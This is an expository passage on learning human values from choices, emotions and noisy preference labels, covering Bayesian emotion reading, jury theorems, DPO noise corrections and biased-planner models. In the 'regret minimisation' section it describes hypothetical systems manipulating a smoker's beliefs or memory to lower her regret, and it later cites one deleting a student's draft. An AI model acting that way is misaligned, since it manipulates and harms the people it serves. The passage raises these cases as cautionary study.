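2. It calculates how he would appraise the result, meaning how he would judge it against what he wanted and expected. This includes comparing the result with what would have happened if he or his opponent had chosen differently.
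3. It converts the appraisals into emotions, with weights learned from the predictions of 554 observers.

Houlihan and colleagues tested the model on 1,512 other observers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.85. The score fell to 0.76 when they stopped the model from drawing inferences from the player's choice, and to 0.66 when they limited the player's motives to money. Regret shows why motives other than money are necessary. When both players steal and go home with nothing, observers expect more regret than when a player splits and his opponent steals. But a player whose opponent steals wins nothing whether he splits or steals, so money alone can't explain why he would regret stealing.

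The model was much less successful with individuals. When observers saw a photograph and a short description, such as "Software engineer at Google", they adjusted their predictions to the person. Agreement between the model's adjustments and theirs was only 0.44, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for the two simplified versions. Observers also disagreed with each other about how to adjust. These adjustments are what matter most for a system meant to understand one particular smoker.

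Language models can infer what someone wants from their emotions in a written story. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tested 567 people and three models, all since replaced by newer ones, on 1,280 questions. In one story, Amy gets into one college but not another, and the reader must infer from her emotion which one she wanted. On questions about goals like this, people agreed with the majority answer 86% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it 71% of the time when it answered immediately and 89% when it reasoned step by step first.

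All these scores measure agreement with other observers. The stick figures and Amy have no feelings, and Houlihan and colleagues say they did not test whether observers were right about the players' feelings. Agreement is enough for part of Armstrong's purpose, because he wants a system to adopt the assumptions people use to interpret each other. But whether a particular woman feels regret is a question of fact, and a system that copied people's expectations about feelings would copy their mistakes too.

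### A second slice of cake

A small calculation shows how much an imperfect reading of regret can add to the evidence from a choice. Someone takes a second slice of cake. Under hypothesis A she values the cake, and under hypothesis B she values her diet. An observer considers the two equally likely at first. He thinks she would take the slice with probability 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B, because people on diets often give in. He also thinks she would regret it with probability 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B. An emotion reader, human or machine, then reports whether she feels regret, and is right 70% of the time whether or not she feels it.

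| | A: she values the cake | B: she values her diet |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that she takes the slice | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Belief after she takes it | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability that she feels regret | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability that the reader reports regret | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Belief after a report of regret | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Belief if the reader were never wrong | 0.18 | 0.82 |

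After she takes the slice, belief in B is 0.6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.40. To use the report, the observer has to allow for the reader's mistakes. Under A, the reader correctly reports real regret with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and wrongly reports regret that isn't there with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which makes 0.34. Under B, the same sum is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Belief in B then becomes

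(0.40 × 0.58) ÷ (0.40 × 0.58 + 0.60 × 0.34) ≈ 0.53

When a mediocre reader reports regret, the observer goes from thinking she probably values the cake to thinking it very slightly more likely that she values her diet. A perfect reader's report would have raised his belief in B to 0.82. Most of the difference comes from false alarms, which make up about four fifths of the reports of regret under A. If the mediocre reader had reported no regret, the observer's belief in B would have fallen to about 0.30.

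This supports Armstrong's remark that recognition need not be perfect, since a reader who is right 70% of the time still provides evidence. A reader who is right 50% of the time would provide none, and belief in B would stay at 0.40.

### Where the link between regret and values comes from

The calculation assumes that she would regret the slice with probability 0.1 if she valued cake and 0.7 if she valued her diet. These numbers don't come from her behaviour. If another observer swapped them because he thinks people who love cake are more likely to feel guilty about eating it, the same slice and the same report would leave his belief in B at 0.28 instead of 0.53. An observer who thinks regret is equally likely either way would stay at 0.40.

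Watching her for years would not settle which observer is right. They could learn how often she feels regret after eating cake, but not how often she feels it *when she values her diet*, because nobody can observe her values directly. The link from regret to values is a normative assumption. More accurate emotion recognition makes the conclusion depend more on that assumption, so the disagreement grows. With perfect recognition, the first observer reaches 0.82 and the observer who swapped the numbers reaches 0.09.

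Systems have learned to link faces to evaluations, but only when something else supplied the evaluations. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recorded 498 people as they trained a simulated agent by pressing keys, then trained a model to predict the key presses from their faces. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) used no key presses and instead trained a model to connect facial reactions with statistics about how a task was going. In the cake example, there is no key press or score for a system to link to the person's face.

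Some evidence supports the assumption, however. Houlihan and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 real events in which a classifier used ratings of 25 appraisals, such as whether the person got what she wanted, to predict which of 14 emotions the person reported. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. So feelings do seem to depend on how events compare with what people want. But somebody had to rate those appraisals, so the study shows that people's reports are consistent with the ratings, without showing that either matches their values.

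Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives a deeper reason to connect feelings with values. He objects to treating preferences as black boxes that take in a situation and put out a choice. In one experiment, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and knew they would get the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five. On a black-box account, they preferred fewer treats, but Sotala doubts they would have liked to be described that way.

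His alternative comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Sotala suggests that the brain does something similar and stores at least part of the estimate as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. On this view, human values are concepts that have picked up such feelings from past rewards and that people now care about for their own sake. He points out that affect changes as such an estimate should. Rats normally dislike very salty water but like it when they are short of salt. Someone who was attacked in a particular street may come to fear walking there, much as a learning agent lowers its estimate for situations that lead to a bad one.

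The theory also distinguishes wanting from liking, which can't be told apart from choices alone. Animals can want something without liking it, and experiments can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala counts liking as the better guide to values, because wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion. If the smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them, that is a reason to give her purchases less weight as evidence of what she values.

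Sotala's theory still needs a normative assumption, because it has to decide to count liking but not wanting. Sotala calls the theory a preliminary conjecture that rests on intuition, and he admits that it makes no new testable predictions yet and leaves out less emotional kinds of moral reasoning. It can represent the smoker's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a smoker, but it doesn't fully explain why she keeps smoking despite that wish, the problem a system trying to help her would face.

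### Politeness, acting and horror films

Whatever justifies the link, it holds only when the emotion is real and is about the choice. In the cake example, the hostess's sister might be on a diet and sitting at the table when the guest says "I really shouldn't have" and makes a rueful face. If the guest would do this half the time even when she felt no regret, the 70% reader's report raises belief in B only from 0.40 to 0.45. Even a reader who never misjudged a facial expression would raise it only to 0.51, because the face itself is misleading. An observer who doesn't know about the sister will do the original calculation and be too confident.

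Armstrong suggested a way to handle insincere statements in *Using lying to detect human values*. Developers would train a system to detect lies about facts, where they can check the truth, and then apply it to what people say about their values. He thinks people's own values feel like facts to them, so lying about either produces the same hesitations and grimaces. That resemblance is another normative assumption. The method would also miss people who are sincere but wrong. One commenter had often met people who truly believed they were kind or loved animals, and never noticed how much of their behaviour suggested otherwise.

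A system that judges emotion only from faces could mistake an actor's weeping on stage for real grief. People recognise posed emotions more easily than spontaneous ones, so such a system could be most confident when the emotion is absent. Knowing that the man is in a play is enough to correct the mistake. This mistake is harder to correct outside the theatre, because people who know that a system acts on their expressions have a reason to exaggerate them.

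Horror films cause real fear in people who value watching them. Someone buys a ticket, spends two hours frightened, and comes back the next week. If a system treats fear as a sign that something is going against a person's values, it will count each visit as a mistake. It would do better to consider how she feels about the film afterwards, when she is probably pleased, or to recognise a narrative in which she loves being scared. In the cake calculation's terms, the probability of fear *given that she values the activity* is high in a cinema and low in a dark street, so the system needs separate probabilities for each activity. That makes the assumption more complicated, as exceptions for politeness did in the sword example.

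Regret has a similar problem with timing. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) uses context and wearable sensors to predict which social media sessions people will regret. It treats regret as the user's own judgement that a session conflicted with what she otherwise values. It cites findings that people rarely regret sending messages and often regret scrolling through a feed, which fits this view well. But it also notes that people regret their actions more in the short term and their inactions more in the long term. A system that asked about regret every evening would therefore mostly collect regrets about things people did, such as smoking or eating cake, and hardly ever regrets about things they didn't do, such as trying a different career.

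Asking too early can also mislead in the opposite direction. *RLHS* (2025) compared language models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that took simulated later consequences into account. People were more satisfied at the time with the models trained on immediate feedback, but those models served them less well and got lower ratings in hindsight. The smoker's relief at her first cigarette is also immediate feedback.

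### When reducing regret becomes the goal

So far this section has treated regret only as evidence of what someone values, but Armstrong warns that without other normative assumptions to balance it, developers might build a system that simply minimises it. (*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "regret" to mean the shortfall of a choice, not a feeling.) A system that minimises regret could help the smoker to quit. It could also persuade her that smoking is harmless, keep her from meeting anyone who has managed to stop, or make her forget that she wanted to. Each of these would lower her regret, so even a perfect reading of her emotions would show that it had worked. A system that measured only short-term regret would have a further reason to discourage her from trying anything new.

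Sotala proposes, as a safeguard, that a system that learns values from affect should judge its own actions by those values. Before rewriting someone's mind to make her more satisfied, it would have to check whether the change is acceptable under her present values, and it could proceed only if it is. He would, however, let a system nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy when this is consistent with their present values. More than one outcome may be possible, because the order in which someone thinks through her conflicting feelings can influence which values she ends up with.

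The safeguard would protect the smoker if the system's model of her values already included quitting. If the system had instead inferred from her purchases that she valued smoking, it could talk her out of her regret without violating the values it had attributed to her.

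## Learning from judgements with random errors

The emotion reader in the cake example was right 70% of the time, and its single report barely changed the observer's mind. But a system that learns from people can usually collect many judgements. If the errors in these judgements are random rather than systematic, collecting enough of them can make up for almost any error rate better than chance, though the number needed rises steeply as accuracy approaches chance.

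### What flipped labels do to a preference

Suppose people prefer option A to option B with probability p, but each preference label comes out the wrong way round with probability ε. The share of labels that favour A is then

observed rate = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The first term covers correct labels for A, and the second covers labels for B that flipped. Subtracting a half from both sides and rearranging gives

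observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, flips move the rate towards 50% but never past it. The option people prefer still gets more labels in the long run, but by a smaller margin.

In the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, people choose A over B 73% of the time if A is worth 1 unit more. With a flip probability of ε = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64%. A system that ignores the flips and works backwards from 64% will infer a gap of 0.57 units instead of 1.

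| Flip probability ε | Labels favouring A | Gap a system would infer | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 0.37 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 55% | 0.19 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column is roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)². Chance fluctuations in a sample shrink with the square root of its size, so a lead 0.6 times as large takes about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many labels to detect.

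Flips also compress large gaps more than small ones. With ε = 0.2, no option can get more than 80% of the labels on average, so no gap looks larger than 1.4. This leaves the ranking of two options unchanged, but it can distort trade-offs. If one person would gain 5 units from a decision and three others would each lose 1, the gain would look like 1.36 and the losses would add up to 1.71.

If ε is known, the correction is simple:

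p = (observed rate − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Here (0.64 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 recovers the original 73%. Developers seldom have enough labels on any one pair to do this directly, so they build the correction into training. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do so for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Training minimises a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model fits a label. They replace it with

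corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the error from learning with n labels is at most proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), so the number of labels needed to reach a given error again grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

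Nobody can observe the true flip rate, however. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a correction and prove that overestimating ε does it no harm, provided the estimate stays below one half. In one test, they reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset of summaries. The win rate of an ordinary reward model's picks against the starting model's default output fell from 79% to 69%. With the correction, it fell from 83% to 78%.

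Their proof assumes that people who made no errors would choose the better option every time. If they would choose it only 73% of the time, overestimating the error rate ε exaggerates their preference. With a true ε of 0.2, they would be observed choosing it 64% of the time. A developer who assumed ε = 0.3 would correct that 64% to 85% instead of 73%, and would estimate the gap between the options as 1.7 instead of 1. The better option would still rank first, so the guarantee holds for the order of the options but not for the size of the gap.

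Flip rates can also differ between labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to labels that look flipped. In the second paper's experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against a model trained on the original labels fell to 46% when 10% of labels were randomly reversed and to 34.5% when 30% were. Reweighting raised the average win rate to about 54%, although it detected only 30% of the reversed labels and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been reversed.

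### Asking several judges

Developers can also ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this method in 1785. His theorem shows that if voters are competent and independent, and are choosing between two options, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*).

Suppose 25 friends of the smoker each judge whether she regrets buying cigarettes, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 friends, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all 25 rely on the same misleading sign, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. If each of the 25 were right only 40% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about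 15% of the time, less often than a single friend.

Real judges' errors are usually partly independent and partly shared. Suppose the smoker is easy to read on four days out of five, when each friend is right 70% of the time. On the fifth day she is tired, which looks like regret, and each friend is right only 20% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the majority of 25 friends is now right about 79% of the time, and adding more friends could not raise that above 80%.

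The example also illustrates a tension between independence and competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) identify in *Jury Theorems*. The friends' errors are independent on any given day, but the friends are not competent on days when she is tired. Averaging over all days makes them competent, but also makes their errors dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it is reasonable to conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that the further conclusion that huge groups are infallible results from unjustified assumptions.

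Agreement among judges provides some evidence of their accuracy. The political theorist Goodin points out that if a large group of independent voters splits 60 to 40, their average accuracy must be either 60% or 40%, but the split alone can't show which. This is a simpler case of the problem with the reversed planner and reward function, which fit behaviour as well as the sensible pair did.

### When the most popular answer is wrong

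List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. The extension requires each judge to be more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. With more than two options, judges can be far better than chance without meeting this condition, and can then vote for the wrong option.

Putzolu, Sarasso and colleagues (2025) provide a real example in *The language of gait*. They filmed an actress walking in ways meant to express eight emotional states, including neutral, and blurred her face. In one clip meant to show disgust, 38% of 110 viewers chose disgust, about three times the 12.5% expected from guessing, but 44% chose fear. If those rates held in general, more viewers in a panel of 1,000 would choose fear than disgust about 98% of the time. In the other disgust clip, only 45% chose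 disgust, but disgust still won the vote because the wrong answers were split between anxiety and fear.

The votes on the first clip still contained enough information to get the right answer. When the actress walked fearfully in another clip, 91% of viewers chose fear and only 1% chose disgust. So an answer of "disgust" is strong evidence of disgust, whereas "fear" is weaker evidence of fear. If one viewer says "fear" and another says "disgust", the vote is tied, but the probability of those answers is about 0.44 × 0.38 = 0.167 for the disgust clip and 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the fear clip, which favours disgust by about 18 to 1.

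This method works only if the judges' answers vary with the actual emotion. The ten judges in Simhon and colleagues' experiment identified real fear no more often than they would have by guessing, so adding up their votes for fear would not help unless their wrong answers differed from one emotion to another.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The calculation above used clips whose intended emotion was known. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate judges' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Each judge has a table of how often he gives each answer when each category is the true one. The procedure has three steps:

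1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's answers with the guesses to estimate his table.
3. Use the tables to calculate new probabilities for the true answers, giving more weight to more reliable judges, then return to step 2 and repeat until the numbers settle.

With two categories and three judges, simple arithmetic shows why this is possible. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. Ann and Ben will then agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. An observer who sees only these agreement rates can work backwards. For each pair, he doubles the agreement rate and subtracts 1, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then

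(2 × Ann's accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64

so Ann is right either 90% or 10% of the time. If the observer assumes that most judges do better than chance, he can rule out the 10%. Knowing her accuracy is useful because a majority vote of the three would be right only 88% of the time. A properly weighted vote follows Ann even when the other two disagree with her, and is right 90% of the time.

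The method depends heavily on the judges making their errors independently. Suppose Ben is also right only 60% of the time, and he and Cal always give the same answer. Each then agrees with Ann 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic, Ben and Cal would appear to be always right and Ann right 58% of the time, so the system would ignore Ann, the only good judge. Two friends who misread the smoker in the same way would cause the same problem.

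Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that every question has a true answer and that a judge's error rates stay the same across questions. Both assumptions are doubtful for preferences. If most people like long answers and Ann likes short ones, the model treats her taste as unreliability.

### Annotators who accept the wrong answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, argues that preference labels contain a good deal of error, and that corrections for random errors won't fix it. Wu tested this by adapting the photograph-swapping experiments to comparisons of chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them why.

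People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In 42 cases (21%), they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. In 69 cases (34.5%), their reasons fitted the answer they had actually chosen, and in another 71 the reasons were too vague to tell which answer they fitted. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swapping afterwards.

Wu sees this as challenging the assumption that labels reflect stable preferences. But the swap came after the choice, and developers collecting labels record the choice without swapping anything. Someone who accepted the swapped answer may still have originally chosen the one she preferred, and the 69 explanations that fitted the original choice suggest that many people did. A direct test would give people the same pairs again later and see how often they chose differently, which Wu leaves to future work.

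Agreement between labellers is better evidence of noise. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, and the dataset's creators had agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. If two labellers each make random errors at rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%, higher than the 10–15% that Wu infers. At that rate, a system would need about four times as many labels as it would without errors. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, though. Wu cites research which found that preferences diverged in over 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons.

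### Reversing labels on purpose

To simulate noisy labels, Wu then reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. In a small model with 86 million parameters, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap in a larger model with 2 billion parameters took about 33%. But the small model's pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

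Wu regards this as a hidden failure because developers who check only accuracy would miss it. But the flip formula predicts much the same pattern. Random flips shrink gaps and preserve their order, and small gaps should halve when 25% of labels are flipped, which lies between Wu's two results. A smaller gap does no harm if a system only has to pick the better answer. The corruption still did some damage. At 30% corruption, the small model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell much less because many of the changes corrected that model's mistakes.

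To measure the effect on a system's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best, a method called best-of-N selection. The model trained on the original labels served as the standard. With 50% of labels reversed, the picks were inevitably no better than random, because such labels contain no information about which answer people preferred. But every corrupted model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, even when the scores are meaningless, so developers can't rely on rising scores as a sign of improvement.

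Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu considers this especially worrying because people are probably most easily misled about close calls. But the test probably exaggerates the damage, because it reversed every label in the chosen group, and someone who is unsure about a close call is more likely to answer at random than to reliably pick the answer she likes less.

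Replacing people with language models would not remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models, most of them now outdated, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu told models that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time. If several models switch in response to the same suggestion, their errors are not independent, and a majority vote among them will not remove the error.

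### Close calls and hidden differences

A nearly even split of labels can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that people can't easily see the difference. Suppose two answers explain how to use nicotine patches, and both are clear and friendly, but one recommends a dangerous dose. A hurried judge with no medical training might choose between them at random, although the difference matters a great deal. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this as

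log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), equal the gap in value when β = 1 in the noisy-rationality formula. The values are those a judge would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention plays the role of β but can differ between comparisons. The default is a pull towards one option for reasons other than its value, such as its length or position. With no default, a value gap of 4 and attention of 0.1 produce the same 60% preference as a gap of 0.4 and attention of 1.

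When attention is low, the information in each label falls with the square of attention. By Xing's bound, telling which of two answers is better with 95% reliability when the gap is 1 takes at least 4 labels if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of labels helps. Random flips also increase the number of labels needed, but attention is likely to be lowest for subtle mistakes, which may be the ones developers most need to find.

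Differences in attention can reverse a learned ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. A standard reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives A a score of about 1.0 and B about 1.1, with C at 0. B's large win over C raises B's score above A's, and more labels of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order.

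Xing also proves that choices alone cannot separate values, attention and defaults, because for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. This result is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with attention and defaults in place of the planner, and the remedy is also to add assumptions or evidence from outside the choices.

To check whether real labels behave this way, Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C would add up to those of A beating C. Departures from this sum accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties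 as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could also cause the difference. Random flips could cause it too. For example, with ε = 0.2, two log-odds gaps of 1 would each appear as 0.57, but the combined gap of 2 would appear as 0.99 instead of 1.14.

Response times might help distinguish close calls from overlooked differences. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, while the times revealed a little. But everything relevant was visible on the screen. Someone who doesn't notice a dangerous dose might choose quickly, and a system that relies on response times would then wrongly infer that the difference was obvious to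 them.

### Collecting reasons along with labels

Asking judges for reasons could show what they noticed and could correct a mistake that more labels of the same kind would not. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red in the training comparisons, a reward model can fit every label by rewarding red. The robot will then choose the wrong box when the larger one is blue.

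Their method attaches a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". It represents the reason and the robot's behaviour as lists of numbers, then splits the behaviour into a part that lines up with the reason and a part that doesn't. Training makes the first part account for the preference. The stricter of their two versions also trains the second part to be equal for both options, so that colour can't influence the score.

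In simulated tests with two tasks, the researchers swapped the colours after training. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a model trained on both tasks without reasons chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the stricter version. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of the labels still gave 78%. The method did worse on one task in a larger test, scoring 86% against 91% without reasons.

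A program generated all of these reasons from the same rules that produced the labels, so the reasons were always relevant. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be less reliable. People choosing films in the earlier introspection study gave only partly accurate reports, and Wu's participants sometimes defended answers they had rejected. If a judge prefers an answer because it is longer but says it is more accurate, the method will train the reward model as if accuracy had determined her choice.

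*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses critiques that people wrote, but other projects use language models to supply reasons afterwards. For *RationalRewards* (2026), a model wrote explanations for existing labels on pairs of images, and about 72% of them passed a check that they predicted the label. *RightDiff* (2026) has a model list the differences between two answers and judge which matter, then discards the analysis if it contradicts the label. These reasons may help a reward model learn, but they are the language model's guesses about why someone made the choice. The checks also assume that the label is correct. If the person clicked on the wrong answer by mistake, the checks discard an analysis that identifies the better answer and keep one that justifies the error.

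## Modelling systematic mistakes together with values

Collecting more judgements does not correct for a weakness that recurs every evening. Under noisy rationality, the more reliably people give in to a temptation, the more they seem to value giving in. If the smoker bought cigarettes on 29 evenings out of 30 instead of nine out of ten, the inferred gap in value would rise from 2.2 units to about 3.4.

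An alternative is to give the learning system a planner that makes the mistakes people make, and to infer the mistakes and the values together. Researchers first wrote the mistakes into the planner by hand, then tried to have a neural network learn them, and later studied how much error a slightly wrong planner causes in the inferred values.

### A café, two donut shops and a detour

Evans and colleagues built planners with two weaknesses. They could have false beliefs, and they could discount the future in a way that made them abandon their own plans. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome loses value with delay according to

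value now = value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so someone would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day she changes her mind and takes the $100.

A naive planner wrongly assumes her future self will stick to the plan, while a sophisticated planner predicts her own lapses and avoids situations that would cause them.

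In the main example, someone walks across a small map to get lunch. Suppose that a donut gives her 10 units of pleasure when she arrives and costs her 8 units one step later, while a vegetarian café gives her 14 units one step after she arrives. One donut shop is two steps away. A second branch is three steps away, on the short route to the café. (The numbers are only an illustration, with k = 1.)

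| Destination | Value without discounting | Value seen from the start | Value seen from the second shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop, 2 steps | 2 | 1.33 | – |
| Second donut shop, 3 steps | 2 | 0.90 | 6.00 |
| Café by the short route, 5 steps | 14 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Café by a detour, 7 steps | 14 | 1.56 | – |

A naive planner sets off for the café by the short route. When she reaches the second donut shop, the pleasure is immediate, so she now values the donut more than the café and goes in. A sophisticated planner takes the detour because she knows she would end up with a donut on the short route, and at the start she values that donut at only 0.90.

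An observer who sees only the naive planner's walk has to explain why she stopped at the second donut shop. If she had wanted only a donut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the café and felt no temptation, she would have kept walking. An observer whose model leaves out temptation must therefore assume a random slip or find some other reason for the stop. Naive planning explains the whole walk if the café is worth between about 9 and 24 units to her. Below 9 she would have gone to the nearer shop, and above 24 she would have walked past the second. Under this explanation, the walk is evidence that she values the café more, even though it ended in a donut.

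Evans and colleagues automated this reasoning. Their system considers many combinations of reward function, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner. It starts by treating every combination as equally likely, then uses Bayes's rule to update those probabilities based on how likely the observed walk would be under each one. Several explanations can remain plausible. For instance, if the detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

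In another example, the same person ate donuts at two lunches and took the detour to the café at a third. A model without temptation implied that she preferred donuts and that her third choice was noise. The joint model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café.

The smoker's behaviour away from the counter could provide similar evidence. If she walks home by a street without a shop, or leaves her bank card in a drawer, a joint model can represent this as avoiding temptation. If she instead goes straight to the shop every evening, her choices fit a love of cigarettes about as well as they fit extreme impatience.

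### Do people reason the same way?

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's. They showed 120 people two lunches at the café, followed by either the walk that ended in a donut or the detour. People gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier lunches. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest.

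The result for the three lunches was weaker. Of 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. But people were clearly not just counting visits, which would have favoured donuts by two to one.

Agreement with people doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct, and Evans and colleagues named finding another standard as a priority.

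Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared people's beliefs about others' motives with estimates of those motives. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of splitting a payoff with a partner, or predicted what a partner would choose. A Bayesian model with a continuous range of possible motives matched their predictions better than non-Bayesian models and over 15,000 models that sorted partners into types. But people started with partly wrong beliefs. They expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead, while the choices suggested the opposite. The estimates of the choosers' motives rely on the noisy-rationality formula. A system that copied people's inferences could update sensibly but start from a mistaken view of human motives.

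### Learning the mistakes instead of listing them

Any list of biases will leave some out, and assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He was too optimistic, but a system that assumed he was impatient might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and then delete his draft so that he could write it again.

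They therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, so a single planner has to fit thousands of walks. The reversed planner with the reversed reward function still fits them, so each algorithm needs a second assumption.

Algorithm 1 assumes the researchers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then keeps the planner fixed and looks for reward functions that explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks.

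Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, then uses it to make an initial guess at the person's reward functions. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the reward functions together until they fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on twelve simulated people in random mazes. One had no bias, and the others had biases (such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or naive planning), random noise in their choices, or both. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum. Ranges cover two ways of training Algorithm 2.

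| Method | Average of all twelve | No bias or noise | Noise only | Naive planning and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67 | 87 | 9 | 53 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80 | 74 | 91 | 77 |
| Algorithm 1 | 90 | 87 | 91 | 99 |
| Algorithm 2 | 85–86 | 86–89 | 88–91 | 76–83 |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | −4 to 3 | −4 to 3 | −3 to 3 | −8 to 3 |
| Assume perfect planning, with an exact planner instead of a network | 72 | 98 | 9 | 48 |

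On average, both algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. The largest gain came from Algorithm 1 on someone who gives in to temptation, because it could use some of her known goals to detect this weakness.

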